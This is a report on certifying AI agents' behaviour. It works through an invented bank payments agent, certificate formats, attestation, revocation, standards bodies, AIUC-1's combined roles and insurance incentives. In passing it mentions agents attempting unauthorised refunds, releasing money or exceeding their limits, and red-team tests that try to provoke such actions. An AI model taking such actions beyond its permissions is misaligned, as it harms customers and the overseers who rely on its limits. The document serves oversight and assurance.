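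The tester reruns the old cases and compares the results with those from May. It also runs 300 fresh payments, in which the agent never tries to release money, and repeats the tests with faults. Overall success has risen from 95% to 97%. But when the agent corrects a mistyped account number and loses the confirmation, it now succeeds in all four runs in only 72% of cases, down from 90% and below the 80% floor. The new model gives each retry a new identifier, so the payment system no longer recognises the duplicates.

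The supplier moves the creation of identifiers from the model to ordinary software. This changes the harness, which is also on the invalidation list, but an engineer can show that the change affects only the drafting of payments. The tester therefore repeats the lost-confirmation tests with new cases and reruns a sample of the other cases that end in a draft. The weak result rises to 96%.

On 22 June the certification body issues a new certificate for the new model, harness and reasoning setting, with its own expiry date. The old certificate stays on file, marked as valid from 1 to 10 June, so anyone investigating a payment from 5 June can see which claims applied that day. During the 12 days between the two certificates, clerks drafted about 4,000 payments by hand. They could have avoided most of that work if the supplier had kept the old model available for another two weeks.

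## A common format for certificates and what it must fix

Suppose bank B is choosing between two payments agents from different suppliers. Both have signed certificates in the same file format, and both certificates give a fault tolerance of 0.95. Bank B's software reads the files without an error and ranks the agents as equal, even though one may get almost five times as many payments wrong as the other when a tool fails.

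A common format can involve agreement on four separate things:

- **Reading:** bank B's software can open the certificate, find each field and check the signature.
- **Meaning:** a field such as "fault tolerance" stands for the same quantity on every certificate.
- **Comparability:** the testers used the same cases, or equally hard ones, so a higher score indicates a better agent.
- **Trust:** bank B has good reason to believe the issuer's results.

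Organisations can most easily agree on how to read certificates, but that alone does not help them reach the other three agreements. Trust depends mostly on who issues the certificates and who pays the issuers, and a file format cannot determine either.

### Two certificates with the same score

These are the test rules behind the two certificates, both of them invented:

| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
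|---|---|---|
| Faults | Short timeouts | Lasting outages and lost confirmations |
| Fault rate | 20% of tool calls | One fault in every run |
| Retries | Software retries up to three times before the agent sees an error | None |
| What counts as correct | A correct draft | A correct draft, or a stop and a message to an employee if no draft is possible |
| Calculation | Success rate with faults ÷ success rate without faults | Share of runs with faults that ended correctly |
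| Counts | 760 of 1,000 with faults, 800 of 1,000 without | 950 of 1,000 |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When faults occurred, X's agent got 240 of 1,000 payments wrong and Y's got 50 wrong. X's score does not show this difference because it compares the agent only with its own normal performance, which was already poor.

X's test was also easier. Suppose the retries fail to clear a timeout 10.5% of the time, as in the Princeton tests, and each payment takes ten tool calls. A fault then reaches the agent in only about 19% of its runs. If all the extra failures occurred in those runs, the agent finished about 59% of them correctly. Bank B probably wants to know how each agent copes once a fault reaches it. For that, the comparison is 59% against 95%, although even these figures come from different faults.

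Bank B can do this calculation only if the certificate gives the rules and the counts. For each fault result, a common format should therefore require the type of fault, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, whether the tester introduced it before or after the retry software, what counted as correct, and both numbers in the fraction.

Shared definitions would give the scores the same meaning but would not be enough to make them comparable. Suppose X repeated its test under Y's rules but used only closed accounts, while Y used only mistyped account numbers. The two scores would measure the same quantity on tasks of different difficulty.

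Even a simple number can be ambiguous. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) includes a sample authorisation record for a shopping agent, with a maximum transaction value of 250000 in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. Payment software often counts USDC in millionths, so a program that read the record without its specification could take the limit to be $250,000 or 25 cents. The record also restricts the agent to parties with a trust score of at least 60, but a reader needs to know how the score works to understand that threshold.

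### What the record has to contain

Hsu and colleagues list ten sections that an Agent Reliability Profile must contain. The table below is a short sample record, with invented details, for bank A's agent after the June model update. The right-hand column is one of these sections, the provenance map, which gives the source of evidence for every material field.

| Section | Entry for bank A's payments agent | Source of evidence |
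|---|---|---|
| Identity and issuance | Versions of the model, harness and tools; named owner and issuer, with signatures; valid 22 June to 22 July; schema 1.0 | Live configuration |
| Claim: autonomy | T2: an employee approves every payment | Measured, from approval logs and planted errors |
| Claim: domain | Failed payments by retail customers | Signed document |
| Claim: actions | May read, analyse, draft and correct internal records; may not contact customers or move funds | Live configuration |
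| Claim: controls | Approval before release, a cap on each draft, a log of every tool call | Measured |
| Assurance statement | An independent assessor tested all four parts of the claim at bank A; no comparability flag | Signed document |
| Floors | No attempt to release money; at least 80% for each kind of case under each fault. Both met | Measured |
| Results | No attempts in 300 runs; after a lost confirmation, 96% of mistyped-number cases correct in all four runs | Measured |
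| Out-of-scope statement | Card disputes, business customers, closed accounts with an outdated record, any other bank | Signed document |
| Invalidation list | New model, harness, tool or permission; weaker controls | Signed document |
| Evidence pointers | Digital fingerprints of the test cases, logs and assessor's report | Not applicable |
| Status and limitations | Each employee reviews at most 100 drafts a day | Attested by the owner |
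| | Attacks hidden in scanned invoices | Absent |

Under the draft, an entry can rest on measurement, the live configuration, a signed document, a statement by a named owner, or no evidence. Identical entries can therefore differ greatly in reliability. "Cap on each draft: 5,000" may mean that a tester tried to draft a payment of 5,001 and failed, or only that somebody found the cap in a policy. The Profile must show when sources disagree. If bank A's policy gives the agent read-only access but the agent's credential lets it write, an untested Profile records the conflict, while testing establishes whether the agent can write in practice.

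The out-of-scope statement helps keep readers from assuming that a certificate covers more than it does. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank. The claim covers two patterns, rapid movement of money and "structuring", in which someone splits a large sum into small transactions to avoid notice. The exclusions include trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies and other jurisdictions. A buyer who knew only that the agent "handles money-laundering alerts" might well assume that it could handle all of these.

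No list of exclusions can be complete, so a format also needs a rule for what the certificate leaves out. Kroehl's authorisation records use a sensible rule, under which anything the record does not permit is forbidden and a prohibition overrides a permission. A certificate could likewise treat everything outside the stated claim as untested, and use the out-of-scope statement to list the exclusions readers are most likely to miss.

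### Comparable tests and realistic tests

The sample record has no comparability flag because the assessor tested the agent in bank A's own systems. It could get the flag only if an accredited assessor ran the agent in a shared reference environment, with the same tools, data, scoring method and floors for every agent. Hsu and colleagues would allow comparative grades only on Profiles with this flag. Every other Profile would have to state that its results are specific to the environment where the agent was tested.

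The reference tests would use a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. The scenarios must be hidden so that suppliers cannot tune their agents to them, and they must change because they are unlikely to stay secret. For instance, when an agent's model runs on a provider's computers, running the test sends the scenarios to that provider.

But a changing set makes results from different dates harder to compare. Suppose bank A's agent scores 92% on the March set and a rival scores 90% on the June set. If an unchanged reference agent scored 91% in March and 82% in June, the June set was probably harder and the rival may well be the better agent. The benchmark's operator could run the reference agent on every new set, if it can keep the same model available. The flag requires the assessor to name the versions of the environment and the hidden set, so a reader can at least tell when two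 agents faced different scenarios.

Results from a shared environment are comparable because it leaves out the differences between banks, but those differences often cause the failures. An agent might do very well in a simulated payment system that answers within a second, and badly at bank B, where the records are a day old. The flag therefore adds nothing to the Profile's level of assurance about live work, and Hsu and colleagues record it in a separate field. A Profile should also state how far each test differed from the real deployment in its tools, data, permissions, response times, faults and customers.

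It is also unclear which parts of a deployment should enter the shared environment. If the environment replaces bank A's approval software with its own, the test no longer covers one of the controls in bank A's claim, but if it uses bank A's software, it is no longer the same for everyone. Hsu and colleagues say this needs more work. They plan the shared environment as the last of five phases, expect it to be the most expensive, and would start with a single domain.

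A cheaper compromise might be a common core of perhaps 50 cases that every tester loads into the bank's own test system along with local cases. Scores on the core would still reflect differences between the banks' systems, but not between the cases. A shared benchmark gives an imperfect comparison, but that is better than none for a small bank or a hospital that cannot afford its own tests and may have no other evidence.

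### Formats that already exist

Several existing formats could carry part of a behavioural certificate. Verifiable Credentials, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a general format for signed claims. In A2A, a protocol that agents in different organisations use to pass each other tasks, an agent publishes a description of itself, called an Agent Card, for others to find. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes "behaviour certificates" for agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of agents on a blockchain, and TRACE is a format for evidence about which software actually ran. The table compares these with the "contextual trust profile" that V and colleagues propose for software development.

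| Format | What it asserts | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Verifiable Credential | Whatever the issuer puts in it | The issuer |
| A2A Agent Card | What the agent offers to do | Whoever publishes the agent |
| A2AS behaviour certificate | Which tools, files and functions the agent may use | The developer, or the organisation running the agent |
| ERC-8004 reputation registry | Scores for an agent | Parties other than the agent's owner |
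| Contextual trust profile | Who relies on the agent, in what way, and which properties need evidence | Whoever writes the profile |
| TRACE record | Which software ran, on what hardware and under which policy | Attested hardware, and a verifier that checks its evidence |

Two other proposals address related problems. Policy Cards express a deployer's rules for its agent in a machine-readable form, and AgentHub would let developers publish and find agents.

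A Verifiable Credential standardises only how to read a claim and check who signed it, so both certificates with a fault tolerance of 0.95 could be valid credentials. Agent Cards establish even less about trust. According to *ANS v2* (2026), an internet draft on naming agents, A2A explicitly leaves open who an agent is and whether anyone should trust it.

The A2AS behaviour certificate lists an agent's permissions and contains no test results, so it differs from a behavioural certificate despite the similar name. The sample certificate is for an agent that writes reports about emails. It lets the agent use Gmail, call two functions for listing and reading messages, and write to one file. Software can then block everything else. Such a list could supply the "actions" part of a Profile. Neelou and colleagues warn that a badly configured certificate may give a false sense of security, and they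 list research on the certificate's schema among their next steps.

The security company Wallarm, with which the A2AS paper's two lead authors are affiliated, has a product that drafts the certificate from the agent's recent behaviour. A person reviews and signs the draft, and the software then reports any departure from it (Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*). This saves work, but if the agent has been reading customer files it doesn't need, the certificate will allow it to continue unless the reviewer notices.

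Reputation scores come closer to evidence about behaviour, but they are hard to interpret. A-Identity, a small project that uses an ERC-8004 registry, publishes its scores from a separate blockchain account because the standard forbids owners to score their own agents. One person can open both accounts, so a separate account doesn't prove that the scorer is independent of the owner. The project also divides its 0–1,000 score by ten to fit the registry's usual scale, but another user's score of 80 on that scale might be based on customer complaints, late deliveries or something else.

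Other drafts add further scores. Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) attaches a behavioural trust score to an agent's identity, and *TrustChain Trust* (2026) calculates one from paired records that both sides of a transaction keep. Hood's draft also sorts agents into trust tiers. In an earlier version, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an agent could reach the top tier, "Verified", and become eligible for financial transactions by proving control of a domain name or by having its founding record in a public log, although neither check involves observing the agent's work.

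A signature alone does not show that anyone has tested the agent, either. Vorion's *The BASIS Directory* publishes signed descriptions that suppliers write about their own agents, and warns in its heading that nobody has audited them. A program that checks only signatures would still treat these descriptions like an assessor's report. *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP)* proposes to mark self-reported claims explicitly, much as the Profile's provenance map does.

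### Checking a certificate against the live agent

Suppose an outside company runs the payments platform to which bank A's agent sends its drafts, and it accepts drafts only from certified agents. Its software could check each request in six steps:

1. **Read the schema version.** If the software does not know the version, it rejects the certificate instead of guessing what the fields mean.
2. **Check the signature.** The issuer's public key shows whether anyone has altered the certificate since the issuer signed it. The platform has to get this key from a source it trusts, because a forger can sign a false certificate with a key of their own.
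3. **Check the dates and status.** The certificate must be in force, and the issuer must not have suspended or revoked it.
4. **Check who is calling.** The platform sends a random number, and bank A's software signs it with the private key for the certified deployment. Without this step, anyone could present a copy of bank A's certificate.
5. **Compare the running software with the certified software.** The model, harness, tools and policy must match.
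6. **Compare the request with the claim.** Creating a draft is within the claim, but releasing money is not.

Checking whether a certificate is still valid involves a trade-off between delay and disruption. *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft on where agents come from, would use lists of revoked certificates, as websites have long done. If the issuer publishes a list once a day, a suspended certificate can look valid for up to a day, during which bank A's agent handles about 330 payments. Asking the issuer about each request is faster, but it reveals to the issuer which organisations deal with each other, and the issuer's server may be down. Kroehl's system treats an agent as unauthorised when the system cannot reach the revocation service. This is safe, but one broken server could stop every agent that depends on it. A signed statement that the certificate was valid within the past hour would be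 a reasonable compromise for drafts, but the platform should probably insist on a fresh answer for releasing money.

The status record must also give the dates of each suspension or revocation, so that investigators can tell which past payments the certificate covered.

Checking the running software is the most difficult step. Under *ANS v2*, every change to an agent's software requires a new version number and identity certificate, and a public log records both. This proves which version the operator declared, but an operator that changed the software without declaring it would keep its old certificate. *ANS v2* also describes a monitor that compares an agent's published details with the log. The monitor can report a mismatch but cannot suspend the agent.

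Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed measurement of it. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) distinguishes evidence about the platform (the hardware and its firmware), the software image loaded onto it, and what that software does while it runs. All three matter because an attacker might change a program in memory after it passes the check at start-up.

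TRACE combines such evidence in one signed record. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record identifies the model and version and contains a measurement of the software environment, a fingerprint of the policy, a statement of whether the software enforces that policy, and a fingerprint of the log of three tool calls. An outside verifier adds its verdict on the evidence. Bank A's certificate could contain the expected fingerprints, and the payments platform could compare them with those in the TRACE record.

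The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in August that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, developed the format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use in banks because automated systems also download packages. The specification is still a preview, and changes to its format may break existing software.

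Hardware evidence has limits that matter for bank A. The bank's processors can measure the harness, but they cannot measure the model if it runs on the provider's computers. The platform would then need similar evidence from the provider or have to accept the provider's word about the model's version. No processor can attest that the employee who approves the drafts is reading them. A TRACE record can also be correct when the account number is wrong, because it shows what ran, not whether the result was right.

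Fingerprints also match exactly or not at all. If bank A corrects a spelling mistake in a log heading, the fingerprint of the whole package changes, even though the correction doesn't affect the certificate. The certificate should therefore contain separate fingerprints for the model, the policy, the tools and other parts, so the platform can apply the invalidation list to the part that changed.

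### Shared vocabularies and crosswalks

Organisations can agree on what a certificate means only if they share terms, especially for faults and domains. The fault terms would have to distinguish a lost request from a lost confirmation, since only a lost confirmation risks duplicate drafts. The Profile's list of domains covers only finance, and even there a category such as "payment exceptions and wire repair" is broad enough to cover two banks whose cases differ greatly in difficulty.

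In the planned pilots, where different institutions classify the same deployments, the share on which they agree can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each put 80 of 100 deployments in tier T2 and 20 in T3, and they agree on 84. Assigning those labels at random would have produced agreement on about 68, so the reviewers achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. The pilots should report this chance-corrected figure and list the cases on which reviewers disagreed.

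Until everyone uses the same terms, organisations will use crosswalks, tables that translate one scheme's terms into another's. A crosswalk can easily hide differences between schemes. Tier 1 in the AGTP draft is the most trusted class of agent, while Level 1 in the Profile is the lowest level of assurance, for a claim that nobody has tested. A program that matched the two by number would class agents with untested claims as the most trusted. A less obvious mistake would be to translate "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" into a passing entry for behaviour, when the standard covers only the company's management system.

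A better crosswalk would mark each translation as equivalent, broader, narrower or without a match, and would keep the original value beside the translated one. Between suppliers X and Y, "fault tolerance 0.95" should be marked as without a match. This is less convenient than a number, but bank B would know to look at the counts.

### Evidence that bank A cannot publish

The best evidence about bank A's agent is real customers' failed payments, which the bank generally cannot show to bank B. The results may be sensitive too. If the certificate shows that the agent often mishandles closed accounts with outdated records, a fraudster learns which cases to try.

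Bank A can publish a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator who later gains access to the file can confirm that it is the one the assessor used. But hashing alone doesn't protect short pieces of data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The bank must therefore mix in a secret random value, or key, before hashing. Kroehl's system uses such keys partly to reconcile permanent records with customers' right to have their data erased. Once the bank deletes the key and the data, the published fingerprint reveals nothing useful.

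A zero-knowledge proof goes further. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that cryptographic methods can prove that a particular program produced a particular output, some without revealing secret inputs. The assessor could publish a fingerprint of 500 graded test results and prove that the agreed scoring program gives 95% for them. Bank B could check the arithmetic without seeing any customer records. Protected hardware offers similar assurance if bank B trusts the manufacturer.

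But the proof doesn't show that the 500 cases were typical or that the grades were right, and bank B will usually doubt these rather than the arithmetic. Allen and colleagues similarly note that a trusted computer can confirm which outside source data came from, but not that the data is correct. Someone still has to look at the cases. An assessor who visits bank A and reads a sample may provide more useful assurance than an elaborate proof, although bank B then has to trust the assessor.

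The format should at least make it obvious when something is missing. *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) proposes a "redaction receipt", which records that someone removed a field. Bank B could then tell whether bank A is withholding a result or the test never took place. Hsu and colleagues leave open which details of a Profile can stay private without preventing other parties from verifying its findings.

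### When the format itself changes

A schema will need revisions, and old certificates must keep their meaning. Suppose version 1.0 defines a short timeout as up to five seconds and version 1.1 extends it to thirty. A 90% result under version 1.1 then reflects a harder test. If the field keeps its name, bank B needs the version number to tell the two results apart, and the old definitions must remain available as long as anyone may need to interpret an old certificate. Renaming the changed field would be safer.

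New fields can be dangerous if old software ignores them. If version 1.1 adds a field for excluded types of customer, software written for version 1.0 may skip it and treat the claim as covering everyone. In the digital certificates that websites use, an issuer can mark an added field as critical, and software that does not recognise a critical field must reject the whole certificate. Exclusions, floors and suspensions in agent certificates should all be marked as critical.

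Signatures can also become insecure over time. The sample TRACE record uses a type of key that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. This may not matter for a certificate that lasts a month, but bank A may have to keep the evidence for years in case of a dispute. The Technology Innovation Institute is contributing signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, so that TRACE records remain reliable for as long as organisations must keep them.

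### Standards work at NIST and the ITU

Official standards work has so far focused more on agents' identity and permissions than on how to report test results. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three pillars: support for industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols that the community develops and maintains, and research on agent security and identity.

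The identity work has progressed furthest in public. Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper which metadata an agent's identity needs, and a reference to a behavioural certificate would be a natural candidate. In August, NIST drew on public comments on that paper in a blog post about existing identity practices that are risky for agents. Booth (2026) followed in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Neither post is binding. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. The project will therefore probably help bank A manage its own agents before it helps a payments platform decide whether to accept an unknown party's agent.

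The NIST centre that runs the initiative began the year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). That document gives ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its limits during training or evaluation. In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the centre released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Neither this draft nor *Key Practices* is a format for certificates.

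The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' agency for digital technology, is at an earlier stage. On 9 July 2026 it launched a focus group on agents that people can recognise, that stay within limits and that remain answerable to the people they act for. The ITU uses such groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). Showing that an agent can be "trusted to act within limits" could eventually involve test results, but the group would first have to decide what counts as evidence.

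Much of the detailed technical work is happening elsewhere. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An earlier survey of W3C and IETF projects, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), found less direct duplication than one might expect. But anyone can submit an individual internet draft, and each draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The draft *TrustChain Trust* is due to expire on 11 December 2026, so a bank that built its checks around it now might soon have to rebuild them.

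## Certification bodies: who tests, who issues and who pays

A certificate for bank A's payments agent can involve six jobs. Somebody has to write the standard, test the agent, audit the controls around it, issue the certificate and accredit the auditors, and an insurer may promise to pay if the agent causes a loss. One organisation can do several of these jobs, but combining any of them can remove a check that bank B assumed was there.

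| Jobs combined | What bank B should worry about |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard and issuing certificates | The issuer earns more if more agents pass, and it can lower the requirements |
| Advising the supplier and testing its agent | The tester judges the results of its own advice |
| Testing and issuing | No outsider reviews whether the tests were hard enough |
| Issuing and accrediting the auditors | An auditor that blocks too many certificates may lose its accreditation |
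| Certifying and insuring | A certificate helps to sell policies, although the insurer may lose money if the agent fails |

Combining jobs has some advantages. The people who wrote a requirement often know best how to test it, and a young market may not have enough work for six specialists. Separating the jobs doesn't guarantee independence. A supplier that chooses and pays its tester, and can hire a more lenient one next year, gives the tester a reason to be lenient now.

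### Three levels of assurance

The Agent Reliability Profile makes part of this visible by recording who produced the evidence. Hsu and colleagues define three levels:

| Level | What happens | What bank A may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | Bank A compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent | This is what the bank believes it has deployed |
| 2. Validated | Bank A tests the agent in the bank's own systems | No critical control failed under the conditions tested |
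| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs its own report | The same, but someone other than the bank ran the tests |

Level 1 should be cheap enough for a bank to cover every agent it runs. Level 2 can expose false statements in the documents, but the testers work for the bank that wants to use the agent. The only change at Level 3 is that the tester is independent. A named owner at the bank still issues and signs the Profile, so in ISO's terms the Profile is closer to a declaration with an independent test report attached than to a certificate.

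Each of the four parts of the claim has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

Suppose the payments platform insists on independent tests of the actions bank A's agent can take and of the controls around it. The bank hires an assessor for those two, tests the domain itself and copies the autonomy tier from its written policy. The levels are 1 for autonomy, 2 for domain, and 3 for actions and controls, so the headline is Level 1, the lowest of the four. An average of 2.25 would hide the fact that nobody has checked whether the employee reads the drafts before approving them. The bank can raise both autonomy and the headline to Level 2 by planting errors in some drafts and measuring how many the employee catches, but not by spending more on the controls.

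A Profile with three independently verified parts and one asserted part has the same headline as one that nobody has tested, so the draft also requires the level of each part. The levels describe the evidence, not the quality of the agent. An assessor might verify that one agent gets 85% of payments right, while another bank's own tests find that a rival agent gets 97% right. The rival may well be better, even though the 97% figure is less trustworthy.

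Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled what makes an assessor independent. They leave to a later phase the assessors' qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and a possible registry that would sample submitted Profiles. They acknowledge that the value of Level 3 depends on these rules.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, already runs a commercial scheme that certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in July 2026, external auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate.

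The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 current requirements, some of which are optional. They cover data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and effects on society (2). Many concern the company's policies and records. For example, a company must have a plan for security breaches and assign someone to approve changes.

AIUC illustrates the method with an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The auditor looks at the settings that restrict the agent's tools, limits on transaction size or rate, and records of tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its scope. The report includes the pass criteria, findings, any fixes and retest results.

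Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control in this example, so an agent could hold the certificate without the safeguard bank A relies on most. That may be reasonable for an agent that books meetings, but bank B would need to know which supplemental controls the supplier had chosen.

Five requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations (made-up information) and tool calls. All four requirements under "reliability" concern hallucinations or tool calls. None of the 51 requirements, as worded, sets a minimum success rate or calls for testing whether repeated runs agree or how the agent copes when a tool stops responding. One supplier could add wrong account numbers as a customer-defined risk while a competitor might not, so two certified payments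 agents may have faced different tests.

Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. That is a substantial number, but testing attack scenarios does not establish an upper limit on the rate of ordinary mistakes. Bank B would also need to know how many tests the agent failed, how serious the failures were, and whether the scenarios used tools and permissions like the bank's own.

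Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. It collects evidence, writes the audit report and gives guidance on certification, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards organisation, has a similar role. According to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI carries out the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. BSI's name beside a certificate therefore does not show that BSI tested how the agent responds to attacks. A third firm, Sensiba, announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026).

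The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every three months and a new audit each year. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports finding no published procedure for what happens after a failed quarterly test. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains when companies worry about these tests, but the question is fair. If the agent fails in March and the supplier has until June to repair it, bank B needs to know whether the certificate is valid in the meantime.

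Certified companies include ElevenLabs, the automation company UiPath and BlackLine, which sells accounting software. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine describes itself as the first agent-based platform for financial operations to be certified. BlackLine's certification in November shows that the scheme has reached work similar to bank A's, but not that an agent built on such a platform will resolve bank B's payments correctly.

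### What a public certificate discloses

The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) gives the company's name, the standard ("AIUC-1 v1.0") and the date, 26 February 2026. It states that AIUC-1 certification applies to a specific AI system or product, but it doesn't name the system or the auditor, or give any test results.

Because the name is missing and UiPath's software lets customers build their own agents, a reader of the entry cannot tell whether the certificate covers one ready-made agent, the platform's controls or something else. The entry also has only one date and no record of quarterly tests, so a buyer who consulted it in September could not tell whether the product had passed another test since February.

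The full audit report may answer these questions, and the buyer should ask the supplier for it. A public registry could still list the product and version, the tools it had during the tests, the optional requirements, the date and outcome of the latest test, and the auditor's name. None of this would help an attacker much. The supplier could share detailed results under a confidentiality agreement.

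AIUC itself warns against relying on the certificate alone. It told the FSB that a provider's certificate cannot show that a particular use at a bank is properly configured and controlled. It also distinguished certification, which shows that fixed criteria are met, from an assessment of whether the controls on one deployment are suitable and working. By that reasoning, bank B should treat a supplier's AIUC-1 certificate as one document in its own review.

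### The case against combining AIUC's roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, but criticises how the scheme works. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. Zeltser reports the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

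The supplier also decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and chooses the auditor. A supplier with one safe agent and five unsafe ones can have only the safe one certified and put the badge on its home page. Zeltser blames this partly on the standard's failure to define an AI agent. AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July, but no definition would stop a supplier from submitting its safest product.

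Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser points out that promises of fast, easy audits have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, a widely used American report on how service companies control their systems and data. AIUC-1 is somewhat protected from this because the auditor doesn't run the technical tests. But if a test is lenient or badly designed, a supplier can't avoid it by changing auditors, because AIUC runs the tests for all of them.

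Helping a company prepare for the tests creates another problem, because a team that has spent two months improving an agent will find it awkward to fail it. Cloud Security Alliance describes a process in which AIUC's team helps a company fix gaps, including gaps in its policies and technical implementation, and then tests the agent. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) lists what a certification body for AI management systems may do without giving consultancy or creating a potential conflict. The body may teach public courses using generic information, and it may look at a client before the audit to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. Helping to write the missing policies goes well beyond either example. Those rules apply to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and do not bind AIUC, but the same concern applies to its process.

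The accounting profession may gain more influence over the scheme. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in October to offer a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026; The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Professional rules for accountants could strengthen the audit, but they would not by themselves separate testing from issuing or reduce suppliers' say over its scope.

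Zeltser's closest precedent is credit rating. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money directly if certified agents caused losses. This is a real difference, since rating agencies did not normally have to pay when a highly rated bond failed, but how much it helps depends on who pays the insurance claims.

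### When insurance makes a certifier careful

Fortune (2025) described AIUC's launch plan as a combination of standards, audits and liability cover, with lower prices for safer systems. If AIUC certified an unreliable agent, the agent would cause more claims and its insurer would lose money. The argument for combining certification with insurance is that this potential loss creates a reason to certify carefully.

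The certifier's incentive depends on how much of the loss it bears. In the invented example below, the certifier earns 50,000 in fees and commission for certifying an unreliable agent. That agent causes 300,000 more in expected losses than a reliable one would.

| Insurance arrangement | Expected cost to the certifier | Does refusing the certificate pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all the losses, and the certifier bears them | 300,000 | Yes |
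| The policy covers half the losses, and the certifier bears that half | 150,000 | Yes |
| The policy covers half, and the certifier loses a tenth of that through a smaller bonus | 15,000 | No |
| The supplier buys no policy | 0 | No |

Damage to the certifier's reputation could change the answers in the last two rows, but the incentive would then come from reputation rather than insurance.

AIUC's position may be closer to the third row than the first. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an agency that designs and prices policies while a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on the size of the claims. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* quotes AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, as saying that "leading insurers" offer the cover, which fits that description. If so, the licensed insurer has a stronger reason than AIUC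 to demand good tests. Relying parties would benefit if AIUC published the share of losses it bears.

Even a certifier that bore every loss might certify an unreliable agent and charge a higher premium, just as a car insurer can make money from bad drivers if it knows they are bad. Insurance therefore rewards an accurate estimate of the risk, but bank B sees only the certificate. If two certified payments agents cost 20,000 and 90,000 to insure for the same cover and volume of payments, bank B would learn more from the premiums than from the certificates.

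The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to successful claims. A policy might cover a payment to a stranger but not the hours that clerks spend correcting bad drafts, or the distress of a patient who receives demands for a bill already paid. LawAI lists ways insurers control their risk, including safety conditions, audits and prices that reward safer practices. Insurers can also refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's conditions, which protects their money but does not undo the harm.

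Finally, the insurer has to be able to estimate the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that data is missing on how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. Test results can partly fill the gap, but they come from the certifier whose judgement the insurance is supposed to check. Rare failures that affect many customers at once are the hardest to price. If 500 certified agents used the same model and one update made them all duplicate payments, several earlier years with few claims would have given no warning. AIUC raised a related concern with the FSB, that dependence on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

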